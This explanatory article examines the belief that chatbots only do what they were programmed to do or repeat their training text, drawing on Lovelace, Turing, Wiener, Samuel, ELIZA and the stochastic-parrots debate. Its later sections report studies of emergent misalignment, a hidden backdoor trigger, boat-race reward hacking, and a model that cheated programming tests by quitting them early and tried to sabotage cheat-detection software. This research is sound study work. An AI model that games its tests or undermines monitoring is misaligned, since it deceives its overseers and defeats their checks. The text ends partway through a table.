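# The belief that chatbots only repeat what was put into them, and how it shapes the reception of AI risk claims

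## How a chatbot produces an answer, and four common beliefs about it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out written requests in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. People who use chatbots, or only hear about them, commonly explain how they work in four ways. They believe that a chatbot follows rules its programmers wrote, that it looks up stored answers, that it repeats the text it was trained on, or that it can be no better than what went into it. In public debate, some people use these beliefs to dismiss warnings about the dangers of AI.

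Judging the explanations requires some knowledge of the machinery. One short question, "Which city is the Colosseum in?", is enough to follow it through.

### How developers train a model

The adjustable numbers are the model's weights, and nobody writes them by hand. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole training process for six models, the smallest with about 1 billion weights and the largest with about 379 billion. The weights start at more or less arbitrary values, and training adjusts them.

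First a program cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts inspect open models, reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could follow. If it gave probability p to the token that did follow, the training program assigns a penalty of −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. For each weight, the program calculates whether a small increase or decrease would have lowered the penalty, and changes the weight accordingly. The model's task is called next-token prediction, and the first long stretch of training on it is called pretraining.

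If the training data contains the sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of Rome", training on it makes "Rome" slightly more probable after "The Colosseum is in the city of". Every other sentence in the collection also slightly changes the same weights. The K2 Team, for example, trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens and four of the smaller ones on about 22 trillion each. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the team's material were synthetic, meaning generated by software. Anthropic is less open about its mixture, but its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include web crawls, licensed collections, physical texts the company acquired, output from other AI models, and chats from users who allowed it or who sent in feedback.

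A model fresh from pretraining continues text. Given only the Colosseum question, it might well produce a second quiz question, because many web pages list questions one after another. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further to adjust its weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of this for the models in ChatGPT. In the first, OpenAI trains the model on ideal responses written by people or earlier models, so that it tends to answer questions. In the second, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them on several measures at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more probable.

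Human ratings usually affect a model's weights indirectly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a procedure in which people rank a model's answers, and developers use the rankings to train a separate reward model that only outputs a score predicting what people would prefer. The reward model then scores new answers from the language model, which no person needs to have seen, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights towards higher scores.

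Other tasks can be scored without human judgement. The K2 Team placed copies of its largest model in simulated working environments, such as a search engine or an isolated computer, and an automatic check, called a verifier, scored whether each attempt succeeded. Training then favoured the approaches that had worked. The team did this separately for five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and then combined the weights of the five resulting models into one. A verifier for the Colosseum question would only need to compare the answer with "Rome", while one for a programming task can run the code.

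All of this acts on one set of numbers, the model's weights. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, writes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and adds no detachable layer on top.

### What happens when someone asks

Once training ends, the developers freeze the weights. Asking a chatbot the Colosseum question does not change them, and neither does correcting its answer. Depending on its policy and the user's settings, a company may keep the conversation and train a later model on it, perhaps months afterward.

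When a chatbot answers, the model processes a prompt, and the user's question is often the smallest part of it. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's website and apps place a block of instructions and current information at the start of every conversation. The prompt also includes earlier turns of the conversation. Many products store notes about the user outside the model, and their software copies some of these into the prompt, so a chatbot can seem to remember someone even though its weights are frozen.

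The text at the front can supply facts that training did not. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's knowledge as reliable up to the end of May 2026. In June 2026 the company suspended access to two other models for some weeks because of United States export controls. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in its version of 9 November, includes a paragraph about the suspension and remarks that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". The software developer Simon Willison, who compares successive versions of these texts on his weblog, noticed that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the president of the United States, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the sentence for version 4.7, which had more recent training data.

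Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, and it uses that version in some of the chats where web search is off. When Willison asked Claude about a passage he could not find in the published text, the reply listed further blocks for memory, search and file creation. A chatbot's account of its own prompt should be treated with some caution, but Anthropic confirms that unpublished versions exist.

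Once the prompt is in place, the model processes it through a stack of layers. Researchers have translated the intermediate state at each layer back into words and found that early layers often give unrelated continuations, while later ones settle on the final answer. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities.

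Then the software picks a token, a step called sampling. It can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. The probability of a token with score s is proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. For example, if "Rome" scores 3, "Italy" scores 1 and all other tokens are ignored, the probability of "Rome" is 88 per cent at T = 1, 98 per cent at T = 0.5 and 73 per cent at T = 2. The weights and the question are the same in all three cases. Because the draw is random, the same chatbot can answer the same question in different words on different days, and occasionally with different content.

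Each run of the model produces one token. The software appends the token to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Lincroft and colleagues write in the notes for their tool that each run can use only the weights and the prompt.

Tools extend this loop. If a product offers web search, the model can output text that the surrounding software treats as a search request. Ordinary code runs the search and copies the results into the prompt, and the model continues from there. When asked about the Colosseum with search off, the model relies on weights shaped by training to answer "Rome". With search on, it can give the same answer using the same weights, but the prompt may already contain a page about the Colosseum.

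### Three things people call the input

When someone says that a chatbot only gives back what people put in, "put in" can refer to the code programmers wrote, the data they trained the model on, or the prompt.

The K2 Team's release makes the difference between code, training data and weights easy to see, because the team published each separately. The code fills 17 repositories and covers data preparation, training and testing. The training data comes to 21.6 terabytes, and the weights of the largest model take up 758 gigabytes. The prompt is in none of these, because it doesn't exist until somebody uses the model. It can be long. Towards the end of next-token training, before fine-tuning, the K2 Team increased the amount of text the largest model can process at once to 512,000 tokens.

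A company can shape a chatbot's behavior through training, the system prompt, or software outside the model. Anthropic trains Claude using what it calls a constitution, a long description of the values and conduct it wants from the model. When it announced a new version of the document, Anthropic conceded that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Instructions about tone or children's medicine go into the system prompt. When users send Anthropic's model Fable 5 requests on sensitive subjects, software outside the model sends some of them to Claude Opus 5 instead.

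These routes also differ in speed. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, had made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. On a Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the behaviour. The next day it began restoring the earlier model, with its earlier weights, which took about 24 hours.

### The four beliefs

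The *programming belief* is that an AI system does only what people wrote into it or tell it to do. It is mainly about the code. Someone who holds it supposes that a programmer wrote code for questions about Roman monuments, or a rule general enough to cover them. The belief also includes the prompt, since a user's request is an instruction too.

The *lookup belief* is that a chatbot finds stored or pre-written answers, with its training data as the archive it consults. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a survey that offered almost this wording, "looking up the exact answer in a database", next to other options such as following a script and guessing which words should come next from learned patterns. The script option is harder to classify because a script could be a set of finished replies, which fits the lookup belief, or a set of instructions, which fits the programming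 belief. Respondents who chose it may not have decided which they meant.

Web search makes the lookup belief partly true of some products, but only for questions where the software fetches pages and copies them into the prompt. Under Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 5 on doses of over-the-counter medicine for children, Claude is to find the product's label and report the dose on it if search is available. If search is unavailable or finds no label, Claude is to give no number "from memory" and to refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Even after a search, the model still generates the reply token by token, and it can misreport a page in its prompt.

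The *repetition belief* is that a chatbot only recombines its training text. "Parrot" and "autocomplete" are the usual shorthand for it. Like the lookup belief, it is about the training data, but it allows for new sentences. On this view, a chatbot can assemble "The Colosseum is in Rome" from pieces of older sentences without having it stored as a reply.

*Garbage in, garbage out* is a saying from computing that predates chatbots. Applied to them, it means that a system's output cannot be better than its input. Most people who apply it to AI mean the training data, especially the amount of nonsense on the web. Others mean the prompt, and that a vague question gets a vague answer. These are separate claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the other.

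People can accept one of the four beliefs and reject another. A history teacher, for example, might think that chatbots only recombine text from the web, and therefore reject the programming belief. She would reason that no programmer thought about the Colosseum, so none could have decided what the chatbot would say about it. If it placed the Colosseum in Naples, she would blame the web pages. A colleague who holds the programming belief would blame the company's engineers and expect them to find and correct the faulty line.

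*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users respond to manipulative behaviour by chatbots, found that participants' explanations of the system shaped whether they held the chatbot, its designers or themselves responsible. Some participants recognised that the system was statistical but still credited it with human-like reasoning, a habit known as anthropomorphism.

Such explanations are usually called *folk theories*, meaning informal, often partial accounts of how something works that guide what people expect of it. The term applies whatever the person's education. Lin stresses that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too, sometimes alongside a technical account. He adds that several well-known slogans about chatbots began as careful arguments of limited scope and became folk theories when people reused them as complete descriptions. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and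 Lou, 2026) collects lay people's folk theories from focus groups.

Folk theories matter most when a chatbot does something odd. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how users react to nonsensical replies. Users with a background in computer science, or long experience of chatbots, treated these replies as errors and carried on. Novices thought the chatbot had acted on its own, found this uncanny, and developed a more general fear of AI.

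### Three kinds of risk claim

A *risk claim* is a public statement that AI causes or may cause serious harm. These claims involve different ways of causing harm, so a belief that is relevant to one may be irrelevant to another.

Claims about *error and bias* concern systems that give false, poor or unfair answers while people rely on them. Anthropic makes one in its instructions to Claude, warning that with medicine for infants and toddlers "a small error can cause real harm". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which involved a less dangerous error, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might itself be responsible.

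In a *misuse* claim, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm. Anthropic said that without safeguards people could misuse Fable 5's abilities, in cybersecurity for example, "to cause serious damage". It gave this as its reason for passing some questions to Claude Opus 5, which it estimates happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. As the firm that sells the model, Anthropic has inside knowledge of what the model can do, and also a commercial interest in the model's reputation for power.

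Claims about *loss of control* concern an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, in ways they cannot readily stop. Anthropic tests for an early form of this, which it calls "agentic misalignment". In the test, Claude uses tools without a user guiding each step and faces an ethical dilemma, and the researchers measure how often it acts badly. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that the rate fell to zero after training on a small set of conversations in which the model advises users about their own ethical dilemmas. This surprised the researchers because those conversations involved no tools. The result shows that training can change the behaviour, at least in that test, but it does not show how the same model would act in situations unlike the test.

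## "It only does what it was programmed to do"

The belief that a machine only does what it was programmed to do is about a century older than the electronic computer. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), the English mathematician Ada Lovelace discussed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote in Note G that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

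Lovelace was making a narrower point than people who now quote these words as a verdict on computers in general. *Ada Lovelace* (2012), a notebook that reprints Note G, shows that she was warning readers against both exaggerating and undervaluing the engine's powers. In Note A she thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could operate on. Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* quotes the sentences after the famous ones, in which she expected the engine to influence science by recombining mathematical formulae and so showing them in a new light. Lovelace did not claim that people would know the engine's results in advance, which would have left little reason to build it.

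In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called her remark "Lady Lovelace's objection", the name it still has. His paper proposes the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Gonçalves (2020) traces the game to a controversy between Turing and several colleagues, including the physicist and computer pioneer Douglas Hartree, who had quoted Lovelace's words in a 1949 book.

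If the objection meant that a machine can never do anything really new, Turing doubted that people could be sure of doing so either, since their original work may grow out of what they were taught. If it meant that a machine can never surprise anyone, he thought it was false: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He thought people believed otherwise because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. A programmer can write every line of a program and still have to run it to learn what it does. Later in the paper, Turing wrote that he expected the teachers of learning machines to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside them.

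Turing wrote *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to persuade. His friend Robin Gandy, also a logician, called it more propaganda than philosophy. But Turing's point about consequences holds for any long calculation, whether or not machines can think.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, connected the claim to the dangers of machines in a May 1960 article in *Science*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with the belief, which he attributed to "the man in the street", that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. Wiener wrote that people concluded from this that humans could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and that many had "pooh-poohed the dangers" on that basis,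 but he rejected the belief entirely.

His main evidence was a program for playing checkers. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written it, and Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explained how it improved. The program looked several moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measured some feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces could move, and each w was a weight that set how much the feature counted and whether it counted for or against. Samuel supplied the rules of the game and a list of features, which he called redundant and incomplete. He also gave the program a fixed preference for being ahead in pieces, which he called a sense of direction. The program set the other weights itself. When looking ahead showed that a position was better or worse than its score, the program adjusted the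 weights to bring the score closer. After 8 or 10 hours of play, it was better at checkers than Samuel.

Wiener put the time at 10 to 20 hours and concluded that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He conceded that the program could weigh only the factors on its list, and that it played the end of the game clumsily because it used the same strategy throughout. But its opponents had not foreseen its tactics and had found its weighting of the factors original.

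Wiener allowed that people might sooner or later understand any machine they built, but he worried that a machine much faster than its operators could do its damage before they understood what it was doing. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The factory carries out its owner's instruction perfectly. Wiener therefore advised people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired.

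Samuel replied in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* gives this sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" in the middle. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. He wrote that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

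Samuel and Wiener agreed that Samuel's program had learned to beat him. For Samuel, this showed how well a person could instruct a machine. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the business magazine Fortune, reported his explanation that the program won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a man years, using only what a man could know. This fits Wiener's account rather well, because if checking the machine's reasoning takes years, its operators cannot check it during the game.

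Beating its author was a modest feat for the program. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls it a milestone that never lived up to its billing, and adds that it left the false impression that checkers was a solved game. But Wiener's argument needed only one case in which a program's choices went beyond what its author could have worked out at the board.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he still thought so two decades later. In March 1981 he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani his comments on an essay Wiener had written in the early 1950s. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, found that essay level-headed, but saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in Wiener's *Science* article. He called it an irony of fate that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived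 to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". In leftover draft text in the same computer file, Samuel accused people who shared Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He told Masani in his covering letter that he had found it very difficult to disagree so strongly and still write a satisfactory review.

Samuel's confidence did not come from a low opinion of computers. In his draft from the day before, he complained that Wiener had earlier underestimated them and mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones.

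### The claim in the press

Newspapers covered the quarrel, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 page headlined "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". By 1964 journalists were using the claim to explain the computer. Burck wrote in Fortune that a computer's conclusions were the logical consequences of the data and program that people fed into it, and that a researcher could get nothing original out of it until "he has painstakingly instructed it how to be original".

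Burck used this to calm the fear that computers would outgrow their makers, but in the same article a similar belief made the psychologist Ulric Neisser more worried about computers. Neisser told Burck that a computer could be relied on only in situations its programmer had anticipated, whereas people expect a human decision-maker to do the right thing in unexpected ones. He therefore thought it dangerous to let computers make social or military decisions.

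Others in the article rejected the belief. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology argued that genes and experience program people too, and that a computer able to change its own program based on experience might one day produce results that surprised everyone, including its makers. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but the first victory over a reigning champion came in 1997, according to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*. IBM's page also describes Samuel's checkers program as improving by trial and error "much the same way human minds learn", a comparison Samuel would have disliked in 1960.

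Samuel conceded to Burck that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and that it might act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect. In any case, he thought people could make a machine intelligent only as far as they understood intelligence, and that their control would grow with their understanding.

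That forecast has proved less accurate than his forecast about the benefits of computers. Burck described the Perceptron, a device that adjusted the strength of its own connections as it learned to recognise letters. Today's language models are its distant descendants. They do not copy the brain's wiring, so they are not quite the machine Samuel had in mind, but their developers did not first have to work out how people write essays or prove theorems. The models acquired these abilities during training, which adjusted billions of weights to lower a penalty score.

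### The argument in four steps

The reassuring version of the claim goes from a fact about programmers to a conclusion about safety. Its steps are:

1. People write the code.
2. The code fixes what the machine does.
3. So the machine does what people intended, or at least what they could foresee.
4. So the machine cannot act against people's wishes.

Step 1 is true of a chatbot's code but false of its weights. Samuel chose which features of a checkers position his program would consider. A language model's developers do not write such a list, and training determines both which patterns in the text affect the output and how strongly. A defender can correctly reply that people also chose the training data and method, but that changes the claim from "people write the code" to "people made the machine", which Wiener never denied.

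Step 2 needs a similar correction. A chatbot's answer depends on its weights as well as its code, since the same code with different weights gives a different answer. Code, weights, prompt and the results of the random draws together determine the answer, or very nearly (small differences in how hardware rounds numbers can matter). This is little reassurance, because a determined process can still do unexpected things. As Turing pointed out, its results can surprise anyone who has not done the calculation, and nobody can do a large language model's calculation by hand.

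The argument fails at step 3, as an ordinary software bug shows. Suppose a programmer means to give a discount to customers aged 65 and over but writes "older than 65". The computer follows the instruction exactly, and every customer aged exactly 65 pays full price. It was "programmed" to do this in the sense that a person's choices caused the behaviour, but not in the sense that a person intended it. The belief is plausible because people's choices cause the behaviour of every machine. It is comforting because it suggests that people also intended that behaviour, which does not follow.

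Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not cover this case, because nothing malfunctioned. Ten years earlier, Turing had distinguished errors of functioning, which are hardware faults, from errors of conclusion, which a machine can make while working exactly as built.

Step 3 also has a weaker form, in which people could foresee the behaviour even if they did not intend it. The programmer could have caught the discount error by reading the line again. But people lose this foresight as programs grow. A contributor to a 1977 anthology from the magazine Creative Computing already thought it wrong to conclude that programmers could accurately predict what their programs would do. Samuel could predict that his program would try to get ahead in pieces, but not which move it would choose.

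### Emergent misalignment

Trained models allow a harder test of step 3, because their developers have no faulty line of code to reread. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for help with some code and the reply consisted only of code with a security hole in it. The replies never mentioned the holes, and the researchers removed comments and variable names that gave them away. No exchange discussed harming people or the relation between humans and AI.

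They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, including what it would do as ruler of the world, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and what a user who was fed up with her husband should do. Some answers admired Nazi leaders, some said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested having the husband killed. Another copy of GPT-4o graded every answer for coherence and for alignment, meaning roughly how well it fitted human values. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it was coherent and its alignment score was very low.

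The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions, which the researchers had selected partly because the answers were striking. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. On 48 further questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent. Most of its answers were therefore ordinary, and a user who asked it a few questions might have noticed nothing.

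The control conditions matter more for the programming belief than the headline rate. The team fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on similar requests with secure code in the replies, and it gave almost no misaligned answers. The developers' code, the starting model and the training procedure were the same as for the misaligned model, so the training data made the difference. For another copy, they kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. This copy also showed almost no misalignment, so the bad code alone can't easily explain the misaligned model's behaviour. The researchers suggest that the perceived intention behind the code mattered, because insecure code that nobody asked for looks like the work of someone who means the user harm.

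A third comparison used a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, the usual effect of jailbreaking. It agreed to such requests far more often than the insecure-code model but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. The insecure-code model had therefore not simply lost its tendency to refuse.

In another version, the training exchanges contained insecure code only when the user's message included a particular marker. That model gave misaligned answers to about half of the eight questions when the marker was present, and to fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent. Someone testing it without knowing the marker would have judged it safe.

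Before they published, the researchers showed colleagues in the field a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The colleagues rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility towards humans. People had caused all of the behaviour by choosing the data and running the training, but they had intended only the insecure code. Neither they nor the colleagues they asked had expected the rest.

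Later work suggests that the effect is less unusual than it first seemed, and easier to manage. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice to take up dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and one with only half a billion weights showed the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that affected models had a pattern of internal activity associated, in pretraining text, with morally dubious characters. Misaligned answers became more common when the researchers strengthened this pattern and rarer when they weakened it. Fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its earlier behaviour.

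These findings support the weaker form of step 3. Developers can now look for the effect before they release a model, and they have some ways to undo it. They know to look for it because researchers had already run the training and observed the effect.

### Meeting the goal and missing the point

Step 4 might still seem safe if developers state exactly what they want and training delivers it. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a case in which training did deliver what the developers had stated. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's weights to raise a numerical score. A human player understands that the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI's researchers used those points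 as the score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

The trained program did not finish the course. It steered the boat into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the program still scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. The program did exactly what the score rewarded, so in one sense it did what it was programmed to do, but it still acted against its developers' wishes. Wiener's bottle factory fails for the same reason. Neither machine rebels or malfunctions, and a more obedient one wouldn't help, because the problem is that the score differs from what people wanted. People often discover that difference by watching a machine exploit it.

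The fires in the lagoon did no real damage, and OpenAI's researchers could see the problem by watching the screen. Such problems are harder to spot when a language model writes long programs that no one reads in full. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. One trick was to quit the test program early with the signal that means success, so the tests never ran. Training rewarded the model for cheating, and it learned to cheat.

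The researchers then found bad behaviour that no reward was meant to produce. When they asked the model to work on software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to weaken the software in 12 per cent of attempts. They had made the cheating more likely by supplying the documents, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. As a remedy, they told the model during training that the tricks were acceptable in this setting. It kept using them, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. As in the experiment with insecure code, the same outputs had different effects depending on how the surrounding text described them.

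### Samuel's reply

Samuel had a good answer to this, and parts of it are right. When a machine does harm, people are responsible. Someone chose the score in the boat race, and someone would have chosen to release that program if it had steered real boats. Wiener wrote in the early 1950s that the dangers of machines were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form, and in 1981 Samuel said this conclusion was still valid. Talk of machines running wild can excuse companies too easily. Samuel would surely have agreed with the tribunal that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake.

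But establishing who is responsible for a harm doesn't settle whether it can happen. Engineers are responsible for a dam that bursts, but the valley still floods. Wiener and Samuel agreed on this more than their tone suggests. The owner of the bottle factory is also to blame for his own ruin, because he gave a careless instruction. Samuel took this as a reason to stop blaming computers, while Wiener took it as a reason to be careful when instructing fast machines.

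His second point was that a machine has no will. Whether a program can literally want anything is disputed. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976) that we can legitimately ascribe wants or intentions to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. On that view, one could say that the boat program wanted points. Someone who finds this absurd can say instead that it selected whatever actions had raised its score. The boat circles in the lagoon under either description. Warnings about loss of control, including those based on tests in which models resisted being shut down, concern what a system does, so they can be true even if the system has no will.

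Samuel's claim that his opponents must either believe in magic or deny the human will leaves out Wiener's position. Wiener thought a machine could follow its instructions exactly and still produce results that its makers neither wanted nor had time to foresee.

Samuel allowed that a machine could show "subsidiary intentions" derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer had specified, and he might have counted the boat's circling as one of them. But then the programmer's "intentions" include things the programmer would be appalled to see. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" becomes true of every possible machine, including one that ruins its owner, so it no longer gives anyone a reason to feel safe.

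Rejecting step 4 shows that a machine can act against its makers' wishes, but it does not prove Wiener's fears correct, because it leaves open how often this happens, how bad it gets and how quickly people can put it right. Samuel's 1981 remark that the fears had turned out "largely unjustified" is a better kind of argument than his 1960 slogan because it appeals to what computers had done by then. Someone today can argue the same way against a particular warning, for example by pointing out that the effects of fine-tuning on insecure code have proved easy to reverse. That argument depends on how the systems in question have behaved, and it does not require believing that programmers decided that behaviour in advance.

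## "It looks up answers or repeats its training text"

The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers, or only repeats text, was nearly true of one of the first chatbots. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that held typed conversations in English. In *ELIZA* (1966), he explained how the program worked because he wanted readers to stop thinking of it as intelligent.

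ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords. Each keyword came with patterns for taking a sentence apart and patterns for building a reply. One of Weizenbaum's examples is the sentence "It seems that you hate me", which fits this pair:

(0 YOU 0 ME)

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The 0 stands for any number of words, so ELIZA splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The 3 stands for the third piece. ELIZA therefore prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU", and it would treat "resent" or "photograph" the same way, because the procedure doesn't depend on what the verb means. If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a remark that would suit almost any conversation, or went back to something the user typed earlier.

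Anyone with a copy of ELIZA's script, the file that held its keywords and patterns, could trace every word of a reply to that file or to the user's own sentences. The only serious scripts at the time made ELIZA respond roughly like a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" to a patient who has mentioned a boat ride, and the patient will assume the therapist has a reason for asking. Users likewise credited ELIZA with knowledge and insight, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

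### "Stochastic parrots" and "a blurry JPEG"

The best-known modern version of the repetition belief comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which made a similar point about readers. The paper discussed models such as GPT-3, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It argued that people understand one another by working out what the other person believes and intends, but a language model's training data contains only words, not the intentions behind them. On this view, readers who find the model's text coherent supply the coherence themselves. The paper concluded that a language model stitches together sequences of words it has observed, based on how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part.

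This is a claim about meaning, and it could be true of a model that stores no whole sentences and writes new ones. The paper makes it as part of a long warning about the harms that follow when people mistake fluent text for the words of someone accountable for them. Models can absorb prejudice from the web and pass it on, and extremists can use them to fill recruitment boards with fake supporters. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper also warns that people can extract personal information from a model's training data, and that larger models are more vulnerable to this.

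The novelist Ted Chiang's New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) compares the chatbot to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail. ChatGPT keeps much of the information on the web, he wrote, but anyone who wants an exact sequence "won't find it", only an approximation. Because the approximation is grammatical, the loss of detail does not show. Althouse's weblog post of the same title (2023) reproduces his example of Xerox photocopiers whose compression produced numbers that were readable but wrong. A smudged copy would have warned people not to rely on it. Chiang used the comparison to explain hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact.

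Chiang's comparison therefore contradicts the lookup belief, because an archive would return the exact sequence of words. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the computer science weblog Computational Complexity a week after the essay, also objected to the comparison and proposed orange juice concentrate instead. On this view, training removes the randomness from human writing as a factory removes water from juice, and sampling adds randomness back. The result is text that people could have written, not necessarily a degraded copy of anything they did write.

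These arguments turned into the belief that a chatbot only repeats as the paper's title became much better known than its argument and people added words such as "just" and "only" to it. Bender, Costello and colleagues describe the parrot metaphor's short history and its influence on popular and educational debate in an interview article. A few of the paper's authors have since explained the phrase in their own ways. A comment under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes one of them as saying that "parroting" describes how models learn, since training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text. That is true of the training task, but it leaves open what a model can do after it has learned the task. The post itself argues that the parrot criticism is refuted on some readings and valid on others, and that the confusion has lasted because nobody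 defined the criticism clearly.

The claim can be read as a prediction about what language models could not do. According to the same comment, Bender and Alexander Koller argued in an earlier paper that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Today's chatbots complete it easily.

### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin, the psychologist who described how such slogans become folk theories, sorts the common mistakes about language models into six types and finds some truth in each.

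| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are just autocomplete, or stochastic parrots | Developers first train the model to predict the next token | Further training, tools and surrounding software change what the system can do |
| They give the average of the internet | Pretraining fits common patterns in a huge body of text | The model learns many possible continuations, and product settings favour the bland ones |
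| They just memorise their training data | They compress the data and can reproduce some passages | Most answers combine patterns from many sources |
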